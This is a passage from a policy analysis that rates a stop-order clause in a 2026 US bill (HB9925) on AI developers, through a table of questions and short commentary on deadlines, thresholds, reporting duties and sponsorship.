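| 7. Who may carry on until the ruling? | The developer must obey as soon as it receives the order | Good |
| 8. Whom does it help if nobody acts by the deadline? | The developer, because the order lapses | Mixed |
| 9. What ends the stop, and who pays for a mistake? | The order must state what would end it and any fix that would work, but nobody compensates the developer | Mixed |
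| 10. Who can weaken the clause, and how fast? | Congress. An official can also raise the size thresholds on 180 days' notice, which removes developers from the law, but cannot lower them | Mixed |

The verdicts are judgements, and a reviewer more worried about political misuse would mark question 8 as good. The extra assessments under question 3 are more useful than they look, because a verifier that learns a developer's earlier statements have become misleading must report this within seven days. This is a sensible way to deal with reports that are true but incomplete.

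Question 6 is the best question to ask first about an unfamiliar clause, because it usually takes only a minute to answer and a bad answer undermines the rest. Section 8 fails it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill went to two committees on 23 July. If the sponsors reintroduce it in the next Congress, they could add the suggested pause in the 45-day period.
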